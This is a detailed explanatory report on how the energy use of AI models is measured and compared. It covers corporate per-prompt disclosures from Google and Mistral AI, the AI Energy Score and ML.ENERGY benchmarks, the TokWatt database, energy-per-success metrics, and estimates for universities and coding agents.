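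Google also did not disclose the total number of prompts. In Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025), Sasha Luccioni and Theo Alves da Costa argue that a per-unit figure is misleading if the company does not publish the total with it, because growth in use can cancel any gain in efficiency. They point out that the GHG Protocol's corporate standard requires totals and makes ratios optional. They also cite EasyJet, which Britain banned from advertising its low emissions per passenger-kilometre while the airline's total emissions were rising.

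Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's company-wide electricity use rose 37% in 2025, after a 27% rise the year before, and that its emissions rose 18%, mostly from manufacturing AI hardware. Joshi (2026), in *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, writes that electricity use rose from 31 to 43 TWh in 2025 and considers it almost certain that generative AI caused the increase.

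Median text prompts can't account for the extra 12 TWh a year. At 0.24 Wh each, it would take about 137 billion prompts a day to use that much, or about 17 for every person on Earth. Joshi may still be right about generative AI, since the total also includes training, video, long tasks and models that Google runs for cloud customers. But Google does not separate AI's energy use from that of the rest of its business, and the figure for a median prompt doesn't help to do so.

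The paper also covers only text requests to one product. It excludes images, video, the AI answers in Google Search and the models that Google sells to developers. When Google released the paper, Savannah Goodman, who leads its advanced energy labs, told reporters that there was little consensus on how to measure even text, and that people had asked about text most, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts*. Luccioni and Alves da Costa later objected particularly to the lack of video, which takes orders of magnitude more energy than text. Elsworth and colleagues leave training to future work.

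Nobody outside Google has verified the measurement, as Vahdat and Dean acknowledge in a footnote. Outsiders can't easily repeat it either because, as Luccioni and Alves da Costa note, Google's TPUs, unlike Nvidia's chips, have no public tool for reading their power draw. Ernst & Young did review Alphabet's company-wide totals, but gave only limited assurance, the lower of the two levels that accountants offer.

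The 0.24 Wh figure is still the best evidence of how much energy a large company's text assistant uses per prompt, because it was metered on machines in service, including idle ones. These objections give no reason to think the figure is wrong for what it describes.

### Mistral AI's life-cycle analysis

Mistral AI conducted a life cycle assessment with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed the results. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives two sets of figures for its model Mistral Large 2.

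| | Training and 18 months of use | One 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes CO2e | 1.14 g CO2e |
| Water | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 mL |
| Materials | 660 kg antimony equivalent | 0.16 mg antimony equivalent |

The materials row measures the depletion of metals and other non-renewable resources, weighted by scarcity and expressed relative to the metal antimony. One answer depletes resources as much as mining about 0.07 milligrams of gold, based on the conversion Mistral AI gives for gold.

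Both columns include server manufacturing as well as electricity. The figures for one answer are marginal, meaning that they cover the extra impact of producing it but not training. Luccioni and Alves da Costa cite the company's statement that training made up 95% of the model's life-cycle emissions. The remaining 5%, about 1,000 tonnes, corresponds to some 900 million answers at 1.14 grams each. Spread over those answers, the full 20,400 tonnes would come to about 23 grams per answer, twenty times the marginal figure. This average would fall as the model gave more answers.

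Mistral AI's estimate of manufacturing impacts is uncertain because it had to approximate them, as no reliable inventory of the impacts of making a GPU exists. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) calls on chip companies such as Nvidia to publish better data. Carbone 4 found that electricity was the main source of emissions and that hardware contributed a significant share.

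Mistral AI published no energy figure for an answer or for training. Readers can't calculate energy use from the carbon figure because they don't know the grid's emissions per kWh or how much of the carbon came from hardware. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity, the answer would have used 1.6 Wh on a coal-heavy grid that emits 700 grams per kWh, 3.3 Wh at Google's location-based average, and 23 Wh on a very clean grid that emits 50 grams per kWh. Any emissions from hardware would lower all three estimates.

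This is also why Mistral AI's 1.14 grams can't be set beside Google's 0.03, although the numbers seem to invite the conclusion that Gemini is 38 times cleaner. Mistral AI used the location-based method. Putting Google on the same basis, at 0.093 grams, reduces the gap to a factor of about 12. What remains could come from several other differences:

- Mistral AI's answer has a fixed length of 400 tokens, and the length of Google's is unknown.
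- Mistral AI assessed one large model, while Google's figure is for whichever model serves the middle prompt. Mistral AI found that impacts rise roughly in proportion to a model's size, so a model ten times smaller would by itself remove most of the gap.
- The two companies draw on different grids, and they may count different parts of the supply chain.

The water figures are even further apart, at 45 millilitres for Mistral AI and 0.26 millilitres for Google. Elsworth and colleagues cite the Mistral AI figure as an earlier estimate that is orders of magnitude higher than their own. But Mistral AI's figure includes water used upstream, for instance in making servers, so much of the difference may come from what each figure counts.

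### Who publishes what

Luccioni and Alves da Costa graded the three disclosures of summer 2025 for method and openness. They gave Mistral AI a B, Google a B− and OpenAI a D for Altman's 0.34 Wh figure, which came without a method. They describe the grades as subjective. They ranked Mistral AI first because it followed an established standard, had outside reviewers and stated the length of the answer, and they marked Google down for using market-based emissions and on-site water. A reader comparing the energy use of AI systems might well rank Google above Mistral AI, since Google gives a watt-hour figure broken down by component and Mistral AI gives no watt-hour figure.

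There has been little progress since. In a March 2026 survey, the environmental website Earth911 found that only OpenAI and Google had disclosed energy per query. It found no figure for Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok, Apple or Perplexity. Its comparison does not cover Amazon, Meta or the Chinese developers, but none of them appears to have published a figure either.

| Company | Energy per task | Related figures |
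|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 Wh, median text prompt, May 2025 | Yearly company totals |
| OpenAI | 0.34 Wh, "average query", June 2025 | No company emissions |
| Mistral AI | None | Carbon, water and materials per answer |
| Anthropic | None | No company emissions |
| Microsoft | None | Yearly company report |
| Amazon | None known | Yearly company report, without total electricity use |
| Meta | None known | Training emissions for some Llama models |
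| DeepSeek | None known | Tokens and machines for one day in 2025 |

Google has not updated its figure. Its sustainability page, *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, links to its 2026 environmental report but still compares May 2024 with May 2025. Google's models and the way people use them have changed since then, and Vahdat and Dean warned that the 2025 result did not indicate future performance.

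OpenAI and Anthropic publish less than the older technology companies. Neither had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions or issued a sustainability report by August 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company under five headings, from AI safety to the sharing of AI's benefits, none of which is energy or climate. *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* (Worland, 2026) reported in November that the company is relying on gas to power its planned data centres and says little about the climate consequences.

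Some smaller disclosures show that companies can report energy use for individual models. Salesforce, a business software company, publishes energy and emissions figures in its model cards, which are documents that describe the purpose and limits of the AI models it builds. It calculates the figures from the type of chip, how busy it is, how long it runs and where the data centre is.

Outsiders still have to estimate the energy use of the closed models that most people use. The September 2026 version of Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* measures open models on known hardware, then infers each closed model's energy per token from the open models that perform most like it. By default, it assumes that the electricity comes from gas generators at the data centre, which emit 640 grams of CO2e per kWh. That is nearly seven times the factor Google applies to its own prompts, so the dashboard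 and Google would report very different carbon figures even for the same energy use.

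## Putting many systems on one scale: AI Energy Score, ML.ENERGY and TokWatt

The AI Energy Score and the ML.ENERGY Benchmark make energy figures comparable by running every model through the same test. This produces new measurements, but only of models the researchers can access. Bahi's TokWatt database collects published figures and converts them to one measurement boundary. It can therefore include closed models, but the conversion does not correct any other flaws in the original figures.

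### AI Energy Score: one request at a time

Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score* tests models on ten common tasks. Five involve text: generation, summarization, question answering, classification and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The others are image classification, object detection, speech recognition, image generation and image captioning. Each task has 1,000 queries from three existing datasets, and each model processes them ten times.

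All official tests run on Nvidia H100 chips. The score is the average energy that these chips use for 1,000 queries, which is the narrowest boundary because it covers only the accelerators. The software also records the energy used by the ordinary processors and memory, but the score excludes it. The test uses a batch size of one so that no model gains from running in larger batches than another.

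AI Energy Score gives models one to five stars, like the ratings on household appliances. The first leaderboard, in February 2025, covered 166 models, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*. The documentation describes the star rule in two ways that can give different results. One divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal bands. The other gives five stars to the fifth of models that use the least energy, four to the next fifth, and so on.

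The choice matters when a few models use far more energy than the rest. If the lowest score on a leaderboard were 18 Wh and the highest 9,462 Wh, five bands of equal width would each span about 1,890 Wh. A model could then use a hundred times as much energy as the most efficient one and still get five stars. If each band instead held a fifth of the models, only the most efficient fifth would get five stars.

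Under either rule, a model's stars depend on how its energy use compares with that of other models. Hugging Face plans to recalculate the stars about every six months, so a model can lose stars because more efficient models have appeared. The ratings compare text generators only with others in the same size class, of which there are three, so a large model with five stars may use more energy than a small model with one.

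Fortune (2025) reported that in the second version, from December 2025, reasoning models used 30 times as much energy as other models on average. One of Microsoft's Phi-4 models used 9,462 Wh per 1,000 queries with reasoning turned on and about 18 Wh with it off, a 526-fold difference. OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model used 8,504 Wh with reasoning, but turning its reasoning down made less difference.

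The 526-fold ratio is probably due more to the length of the answers than to reasoning itself. Without reasoning, Phi-4 used about 65 joules per answer, which an H100 at half power uses in a fifth of a second. A model of that size can write little more than a sentence in that time if it handles one request at a time.

### ML.ENERGY: imitating a busy service

The ML.ENERGY Benchmark, from the University of Michigan, also counts only the energy of the accelerators, but it runs them as a commercial service would. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, describe how it works for text. They load the model into vLLM, a program that many real services use, and submit the whole set of requests at once. The server takes on as many requests as its batch limit allows and starts a new one whenever another finishes. The researchers ignore the start and end of the run, when the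 batch is only partly full, and measure the steady period between them:

*energy per answer = (energy in the steady period ÷ tokens written in that period) × average tokens per answer*

Batch size affects the energy used per token because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory each time it writes a token. When it handles many requests together, one read serves all of them. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five.

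The 2025 study found that a service running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, could use 44% less energy per answer than at its fastest setting and still generate about 13 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

Memory limits the size of the batch. Each request needs its own working memory, which grows as the answer gets longer, so a chip can handle fewer long answers at once. The 2026 study shows the effect on Qwen 3 32B, a model that can answer with or without reasoning, on Nvidia's newer B200 chip:

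| | Chat, no reasoning | Problem solving, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 requests | 128 requests |
| Average answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Energy per token | 0.15 joules | 0.31 joules |
| Energy per answer | 0.026 Wh | 0.61 Wh |

The reasoning answer is 11 times as long, but it uses 23 times as much energy because each token also takes twice as much. Across all the models in the study, chat answers averaged 0.05 Wh and reasoning answers 1.3 Wh.

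In February, ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced version 3.0 of the leaderboard, which added reasoning tasks and the B200 chip. The study behind it covers 46 models, seven tasks and 1,858 combinations of model, chip and settings. The University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026) reports that open models differ in energy use by a factor of 300 on some tasks.

### Which test comes closer to real use

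Chung and colleagues object that a batch size of one does not reflect how companies deploy models, though they add that other benchmarks serve different purposes and are not wrong. The AI Energy Score measured 1.72 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B. Oviedo and colleagues reduced this to about 1 Wh to allow for a more compact number format, but they still consider it far too high for a large service.

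Testing one request at a time can rank models wrongly because batch size affects some models' energy use more than others'. Microsoft's Phi-3 Small has nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3 Mini, yet it can use less energy in large batches because each request takes up less memory. Batch size can also change which number format uses less energy. In the 2026 study, an 8-bit format typically used 30% more energy than a 16-bit one in batches of 8 to 16, but 11% less in batches above 64.

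The choice of chip seems to matter much less for rankings. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes*, ran the same models on four kinds of hardware. Energy use ranged from about half to 2.2 times that of the reference machine, but the models ranked in almost the same order.

The AI Energy Score is therefore a reasonable guide for someone running a model alone on one machine, and ML.ENERGY is a better one for a large service. Real services use more energy per answer than ML.ENERGY measures, because they have quiet hours and its test machines are always fully loaded.

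The tests also differ widely on how much energy reasoning adds. The average ratio of energy use with reasoning to energy use without it is 30 in the AI Energy Score and 25 in ML.ENERGY, but ML.ENERGY compares hard problems with ordinary chat. Yang and Armour gave the same models the same problems with reasoning on and off, and found an average ratio of only 3.7. This is probably partly because models write fairly long answers to mathematics and coding problems even without a reasoning mode. Yang and Armour also capped the length of answers, and 17% of responses hit the cap with reasoning on, compared with 3% with it off. Their ratio is more relevant to a user deciding whether to turn reasoning on for a hard problem, while the higher ratios are more relevant to someone who leaves it on for simple questions.

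### Closed models

Neither benchmark can measure a query to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, because outsiders can't run these models or read the meters of the machines that run them. Developers can take part in Hugging Face's benchmark without handing over their models. A company downloads a sealed software package, runs the test on its own H100s, uploads the log files and attests that they are accurate. The model has to work with Hugging Face's software libraries. Companies can also run ML.ENERGY's software privately, but they don't have to publish the results.

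Even if a company submitted a closed model, the score would measure the model on a test machine, handling one request at a time. It would leave out the batching, supporting models and idle capacity of the actual service. Google serves Gemini on its own TPUs, so an H100 result would be a poor estimate of the energy a Gemini prompt uses.

### How TokWatt converts published figures

Bahi compiled 134 estimates from 13 sources published between 2023 and 2026. About half are for closed models. Only 22 are direct measurements, while 98 come from calculations like those outsiders have made for ChatGPT.

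For each estimate, Bahi recorded whether the source included each of the five boundary components fully, partly, approximately or not at all, or left this unstated. Of the 132 estimates with an energy value, 127 include accelerators, 112 include the rest of the server and 94 include facility overhead. Only one, from Google, fully includes idle capacity. Five have no stated boundary, including Altman's 0.34 Wh.

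TokWatt converts everything to a boundary that covers the server and the building, but not idle capacity or embodied impact. Each figure gets one of three multipliers:

| What the published figure counts | Multiply by | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators only | 1.72 | 3 |
| The server, but no facility overhead | 1.13 | 19 |
| Server and facility, or boundary unknown | 1 | 110 |

The 1.72 comes from Google's measurement, in which accelerators used 58% of the total (1 ÷ 0.58 = 1.72). The 1.13 is the median of four PUE values in the sources. Six estimates in the last row come from journalists who had already doubled the chips' energy to account for everything else, so Bahi did not adjust them.

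The first multiplier is slightly too high for its purpose because Google's total includes idle machines, which TokWatt's boundary leaves out. Without them, Google's published components give a ratio of about 1.57. The error affects only three estimates.

Bahi checked the method on Google's two figures for the same prompts, the narrow 0.10 Wh and the full 0.24 Wh:

*0.10 Wh × 1.72 = 0.17 Wh*

The result equals Google's own total for its most efficient data centres, the only ones the narrow figure covers. It is still 28% below 0.24 Wh because the conversion corrects the boundary but not the choice of sites. This is a weak test of the method, since the multiplier came from the same Google study.

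How busy the machines were differs from one source to the next, so no fixed multiplier can correct for it. The effect can easily exceed the boundary correction, which multiplies energy by 1.72 to account for everything outside the accelerators. In ML.ENERGY's tests, batching alone changed energy per token by a factor of three to five.

### What TokWatt found

The 33 estimates for a short chat answer vary by a factor of about 100, from 0.032 Wh for an open model with eight billion parameters to 3.3 Wh for ChatGPT (de Vries's figure, after conversion). But five estimates for the default models of ChatGPT and Gemini, or for a typical large service, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, a factor of 1.8.

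The conversion rule did not cause this agreement, because all five estimates have a multiplier of 1. The range narrowed because Bahi selected estimates for similar services doing similar work. The outside estimates also share some of their inputs. Bahi's chat group includes two other estimates, for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and adding them widens the range to a factor of four.

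TokWatt gives a reference value and a range for each task. The reference value is the median of estimates that meet stated criteria, and the range includes the sources' own margins of error.

| Task | Reference value | Range | Estimates used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 7 |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 Wh | 3 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 Wh | 3 |
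| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | 10 |
| Short video | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh | 3 |

The chat value hardly depends on the multipliers and stays at 0.34 Wh even if Bahi applies none. The middle estimate of the seven appears to be Altman's unexplained figure, but removing it would make little difference because the estimates on either side are close to it.

The reasoning value is much less reliable. Nine of its ten estimates come from *How Hungry is AI?*, whose assumed batch size of eight probably makes its figures for large services too high. ML.ENERGY measured an average of 1.3 Wh for a reasoning answer, which becomes 2.2 Wh with Bahi's multiplier, about half the reference value of 4.7 Wh. The models differ, so this doesn't show that the reference value is wrong, but it suggests that busy machines can do the work with less energy.

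The reference value for video depends heavily on which clips are included. Bahi included only clips of at least 4.5 seconds that met certain standards of smoothness and model size or quality. The median of all nine video estimates is 29 Wh, less than a quarter of the reference value. Chung and colleagues found a similarly wide range in their 2026 tests, from 7 to 322 Wh for the accelerators alone. The highest figure came from a model that generates 129 frames at high resolution. A per-video figure is therefore too vague unless it includes the video's length and resolution.

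*How Hungry is AI?* supplies 91 of the 134 estimates in the database, and 12 of the 19 reference values are based on a single source. Bahi warns against using TokWatt to rank named products or to meet reporting rules.

Some engineers at the computer maker Dell would not convert figures at all. In *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, Singh, Pflueger and colleagues (2026) take numerical comparisons between papers literally only when the workload, hardware, software and definitions all match. They note that software updates alone can shift performance by 10 to 30%. In one study they cite, the same image model on the same device took 2.3 milliseconds with one program and 285 with another.

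That rule makes sense for choosing between two similar models, where a 30% error could reverse the result, but it would also rule out nearly every comparison that involves a closed model. TokWatt's ranges for a video and a chat answer don't overlap, so its figures are good enough to show that a video takes far more energy, but not that one company's chatbot is more efficient than another's.

### Per token, per answer or per success

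*Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) argues for reporting energy per token alongside accuracy. This measure helps engineers compare chips or settings for one model. But models differ in how much they write, so ML.ENERGY reports energy per answer. In its chat test, Mistral Large's answers were on average 36% longer than those of Mixtral 8x7B, another model from the same company.

Counting tokens without measuring energy is also not a reliable way to compare models' energy use. Yang and Armour found that in 18 to 24% of model pairs, the model that generated fewer tokens used more energy. Two models that generated almost the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy use.

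Energy per answer reflects an answer's length but not whether it is correct. Among models that scored above 80% on a competition mathematics test, Yang and Armour measured between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer, depending on the model and hardware. These models have similar scores, so the 33-fold range comes almost entirely from differences in energy use.

For jobs that take several attempts, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, divide all the energy used, including that of failed attempts, by the number of successes. If every job uses the same energy on average, this comes to:

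*energy per success = energy per job ÷ success rate*

A model that uses 1 Wh per job and succeeds 40% of the time needs 2.5 Wh per success. One that uses 2 Wh per job and succeeds 90% of the time needs about 2.2 Wh, so it is more efficient despite using more energy per job. In general, a model that uses more energy per job is more efficient only if its success rate is higher by an even larger factor. If the first model succeeded 60% of the time, the second would need a success rate above 120%, which is impossible.

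Panigrahy and colleagues tested eight models on 11,621 jobs. Ranking the models by energy per success instead of energy per job changed which model came first in 6 of 14 rankings. They also compared a single model call with an agent that plans, uses tools and retries. The agent used more energy per success in 41 of 45 comparisons, because the single call already succeeded often. In the other four, the model usually got a calculation wrong on its own, and the agent passed it to a calculator.

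A job can count as a success only if its result is correct, since a system can finish a job and still get it wrong. In a test of tool use, the model Granite 8B completed all 30 jobs but passed the correctness check on none.

The unit can change which version of a model looks best. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, compared versions of the same models that store their parameters in 4 or 8 bits. The 4-bit versions used 6 to 16% less energy per token on average. But on one database query, the 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B needed 59% more tokens to finish, although both versions succeeded in all ten attempts:

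*0.86 (energy per token) × 1.59 (tokens) × 0.94 (tools and waiting) ≈ 1.29*

The version that saved 14% per token therefore used 29% more energy for the same result. In the worst case, the 4-bit version used 3.5 times as much. Some of the extra tokens came from badly formed instructions to tools and from repeating tests that had already passed.

### How a rating could treat a costlier, better model

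The AI Energy Score's star ratings do not reflect accuracy, so a model that gives short, wrong answers can get five stars. Hugging Face advises users to check accuracy separately.

Rating models by energy per success would penalise wrong answers, but perhaps not enough. A model that uses 0.01 Wh per answer and is right 5% of the time uses 0.2 Wh per success. It would rank above a model that uses 0.5 Wh per answer and is right 95% of the time, because the second model uses 0.53 Wh per success. Few people would want the first model, especially since they often can't tell which of its answers are right. *Intelligence Per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that relates accuracy to power, which has the same weakness when a single ratio decides the ranking.

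Yang and Armour keep score and energy separate for this reason. They look for models on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model scores at least as well for the same energy or less. Only 21 of 82 configurations qualified. Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning did not, because it scored 77.6 and used 27 times as much energy as Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning, which scored 79.5. Gemma did better on both measures, so any sensible rating should mark Granite down.

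The frontier does not rank the remaining 21. The highest scores all came from models with reasoning on, but in each size group a model without reasoning came within five points while using a sixth to a quarter of the energy. Whether five points justify the extra energy depends on the job. *Tug of Watts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, adds a distance-based rating to the frontier to separate models more clearly. Any such rating depends on a judgement about how much extra energy a gain in accuracy justifies, and a hospital may reasonably judge this differently from a shop.

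A better rating would set a minimum success rate for each task and rank the models that meet it by energy used per success. A model that uses more energy per attempt would get credit for succeeding more often. Unreliable models would get no rating, even if they used little energy. MLPerf Power, an industry benchmark for computer systems, already requires systems to meet accuracy targets before their energy efficiency is compared. The minimum would have to be higher for medical advice than for suggesting film titles.

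The rating would also have to fix the maximum length of an answer. In Yang and Armour's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last of four models in mathematics when answers were limited to 32,000 tokens, but first at the highest limit. Raising the limit increased energy use to as much as 6.1 times the original amount.

This approach works for mathematics, code and other tasks whose results a program can check. Much of what people ask chatbots for, such as a letter or a summary, has no single correct result. For those tasks, energy per answer is still the most practical unit, provided the rating also gives the answers' length and some measure of their quality.

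## From a typical query to an organisation's total: universities and coding agents

An organisation can estimate the electricity its AI use consumes by multiplying the number of prompts its users send by a published figure per prompt, such as Google's 0.24 Wh. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, calculated that for Australian universities this method gives less than a third of the modelled total for 2026, and about a fifteenth of the total in a scenario for 2030.

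### A model of AI use at a university

Garland and Heneghan, who work at Griffith University in Queensland, first estimate the energy of a single request from its length:

*energy per request = machine power × (input tokens × time per input token + output tokens × time per output token) × PUE × 1.31*

The 1.31 allowance for networking and idle capacity and the 70% power assumption both come from Oviedo and colleagues. The designs of closed AI models are secret, so the calculation uses four sets of specifications based on large open systems. Garland and Heneghan checked the predicted speeds against Nvidia's benmarks of open models, and 12 of 13 predictions were within a factor of two of the measured speed.

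They then simulate many universities, each with its own number of users, messages and mix of tasks, and add up a year of requests. The requests fall into six classes:

| Request class | Assumed share of messages | Median energy | Mean energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 20–40% | 0.14 Wh | 0.26 Wh |
| Long document | 15–30% | 0.17 Wh | 0.32 Wh |
| Code completion | 5–10% | 0.21 Wh | 0.46 Wh |
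| Answer from retrieved documents | 10–25% | 0.46 Wh | 0.86 Wh |
| Reasoning | 12–25% | 0.85 Wh | 1.60 Wh |
| Deep problem solving | 2–10% | 2.42 Wh | 5.46 Wh |
| All requests (reference mix) | | 0.30 Wh | 0.80 Wh |

The overall median of 0.30 Wh is close to the figures from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. This is only weak support for the model, partly because several of the model's assumptions come from the Microsoft study.

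The 10% of requests that use the most electricity account for 58% of the total, and the top 1% account for 23%. If deep problem solving made up 6% of messages, it would use about a third of the electricity for all messages.

Garland and Heneghan consider three scenarios. In "observed use", staff and students mostly adopt AI on their own initiative, and active users send about 30 messages a week. In the "institution-supported" scenario, the university provides licences and training, and the most likely number is 40. The "high-integration" scenario for 2030 assumes about 80 messages a week and much heavier use of agents. For a university with 20,000 students, the results are:

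| | 2026, observed use | 2026, institution-supported | 2030, high integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' messages per year | 17.2 million | 32.1 million | 64.6 million |
| Model calls per year | 19.4 million | 44.2 million | 140.2 million |
| Electricity per year (mean) | 17.3 MWh | 53.9 MWh | 287.4 MWh |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 3.1–47.1 MWh | 9.8–144.8 MWh | 41.5–830.7 MWh |
| Median energy × messages | 5.1 MWh | 9.5 MWh | 19.2 MWh |
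| Mean total ÷ shortcut | 3.4 | 5.7 | 15 |

All Australian universities together would use 1.5 GWh a year (range 0.3 to 4.0) at the observed level of use and 24 GWh a year (range 3.4 to 69) in the 2030 scenario.

### Skewed requests and hidden model calls

The shortcut fails because some messages use far more energy than the median message, so totals must be calculated from the mean, and because agents make model calls that users never see. The study's totals allow a rough estimate of each effect.

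Under observed use, ordinary conversation uses 87% of the electricity and averages about 0.88 Wh per message. That average is three times the energy of the median request, so skew alone makes the shortcut's estimate too low by a factor of about three. Calls made by agents and other software use the remaining 13%, which brings the total to 1.15 times that of conversation alone. In the 2030 scenario, a message still averages about 0.89 Wh, but conversation uses only 20% of the electricity, so these calls bring the total to five times that of conversation alone.

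*2026: 2.95 (skew) × 1.15 (hidden calls) ≈ 3.4*

*2030: 3.0 (skew) × 5.0 (hidden calls) ≈ 15*

The growth from 3.4 to 15 therefore comes entirely from the hidden calls. The 2030 scenario has only about 1.2 of these calls per message, but each uses around 3 Wh because agents feed documents and tool results back into the model. Garland and Heneghan assume this adds 3,000 to 50,000 tokens to a call. The added text accounts for 43% of the electricity in the scenario.

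Using a mean instead of a median corrects only part of the error. Even if a university multiplied its exact number of model calls in 2030 by the mean of 0.80 Wh, it would count only 39% of its total AI energy use, because agents' calls are much longer than the average request.

The evidence is better for skew than for hidden calls. Oviedo and colleagues also found a mean more than twice the median, although the exact factor depends on the mix of tasks, which nobody has measured at universities. For hidden calls, Garland and Heneghan had to assume how often a message sets off an agent, how many calls the agent makes and how often those calls carry extra text. They based these assumptions on studies of agents elsewhere, not on university logs. The factor of 15 follows from these assumptions and is not a forecast.

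The number of messages is better supported. ChatGPT's consumer data imply about 26 messages a week for each active user, while Virginia Tech reported 34 and Cedarville University 49. The range around each total is wide, but a university can narrow it by counting its own messages.

The 2030 scenario also keeps energy efficiency at today's level. If efficiency improved eightfold, the total would fall from 287 to 36 MWh, and today's median figure would be too low by a factor of about 2 instead of 15. Electricity use would stay at the level observed in 2026 only if efficiency improved 17-fold.

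These errors hardly matter yet for most universities. Garland and Heneghan compared their results with the supply-chain and other indirect emissions that 21 Australian universities report. AI use came to roughly 0.1% of these emissions in 2026 and about 1% in the 2030 scenario.

### Two users' logs of coding agents

Coding agents record their token counts, so users can rely on data about hidden calls instead of assumptions. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) analyses logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads files, writes and runs code, and responds to the results.

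Claude Code loads about 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before the user types anything. Each time the agent runs a command, the user's computer sends the result to the model along with the whole conversation so far, so one typed message can start five or ten long requests. Couch's median session had 5 typed messages, 19 tool results and 592,439 tokens.

Most of those tokens are text that the model has already processed. The provider stores the results in a cache, and reading them back takes less energy than processing fresh text, though no provider discloses how much less.

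Couch estimated the energy per token from Epoch AI's figure of 40 Wh for a request with about 100,000 tokens of input and 530 of output. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input, and Couch assumed that energy follows the same ratio:

*input rate = 40 Wh ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) million tokens ≈ 390 Wh per million tokens*

Output tokens then use an estimated 1,950 Wh per million. The estimate for cached input is 39 Wh per million, a tenth of the figure for normal input, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for it. By these estimates, Couch's median session used 41 Wh, and a median working day, with two or three agents running at once for a few hours, used 1,300 Wh.

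The factors are rough, partly because companies set prices for business reasons. Couch calls the assumption that energy use follows price "pretty silly". Epoch AI made its estimate for GPT-4o, not Claude, and assumed an inefficient way of handling long inputs. To be pessimistic, Couch used the longest of Epoch AI's three cases. The 10,000-token case would give about half as much energy per token.

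A comparison with Anthropic's computing capacity suggests that the result is at least the right order of magnitude. Couch's usage came to about 75 Wh per dollar. If that rate applied to all of Anthropic's revenue, which was about $10 billion a year at the time, the company's models would draw about 85 megawatts. An Epoch AI researcher had put the figure at more than 80 megawatts.

### A worked session

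Suppose a long session writes 50,000 tokens, reads 500,000 tokens of fresh input and rereads 5 million from the cache. Couch's factors give:

| Kind of token | Tokens | Wh per million | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.05 million | 1,950 | 97.5 Wh |
| Fresh input | 0.5 million | 390 | 195 Wh |
| Cached input | 5 million | 39 | 195 Wh |
| Total | 5.55 million | | 488 Wh |

The output makes up less than 1% of the tokens but uses a fifth of the energy. The total depends heavily on how much energy cached input uses. If it used 1% as much per token as fresh input, the session would take 312 Wh, and at 25% it would take 780 Wh. A calculator that treated all the input as fresh would give about 2,240 Wh.

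The range of 1 to 25% comes from The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own Claude Code use. His 1,138 typed prompts led to about 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, of which 96% were cached input. He applied three published sets of factors and estimated the total at around 170 kWh (range 70 to 330), or about 150 Wh per prompt. At the published rate for a chat prompt, 1,138 prompts would have used 0.3 kWh.

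Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, 15 times as much as Couch's. Almost all of the difference comes from how the two men work, since both estimates come to 60 to 70 Wh per million tokens. Hausfather's sessions used around ten million tokens, often with several agents analysing large datasets. The similar per-token figures are weak evidence of the true energy use, because both estimates infer the energy used for cached input from Anthropic's prices.

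Bahi's reference value of 321 Wh for a coding-agent session is the midpoint of these two estimates and doesn't represent either user's consumption. He regards the figures for agents as the least certain in his database. An organisation would get a better estimate by counting its own tokens than by multiplying its number of sessions by 321 Wh.

A few heavy users can dominate an organisation's total. One person using AI at Hausfather's rate would consume about 1.1 MWh a year. Sixteen such people would consume as much as Garland and Heneghan estimate for a university of 20,000 students under observed use.

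Claude Code's logs repeat the same usage record on several lines, so adding up every line more than doubles the token total. Both Couch and Hausfather removed the duplicates. Hausfather also found that Claude, which helped with his analysis, had counted every file twice.

### Entering purchased AI in a company's accounts

The GHG Protocol divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers fuel the company burns, Scope 2 covers energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers its supply chain and other indirect sources. AI services from an outside provider belong in the first category of Scope 3, purchased goods and services. That category covers all emissions up to delivery of the service, including those from making servers.

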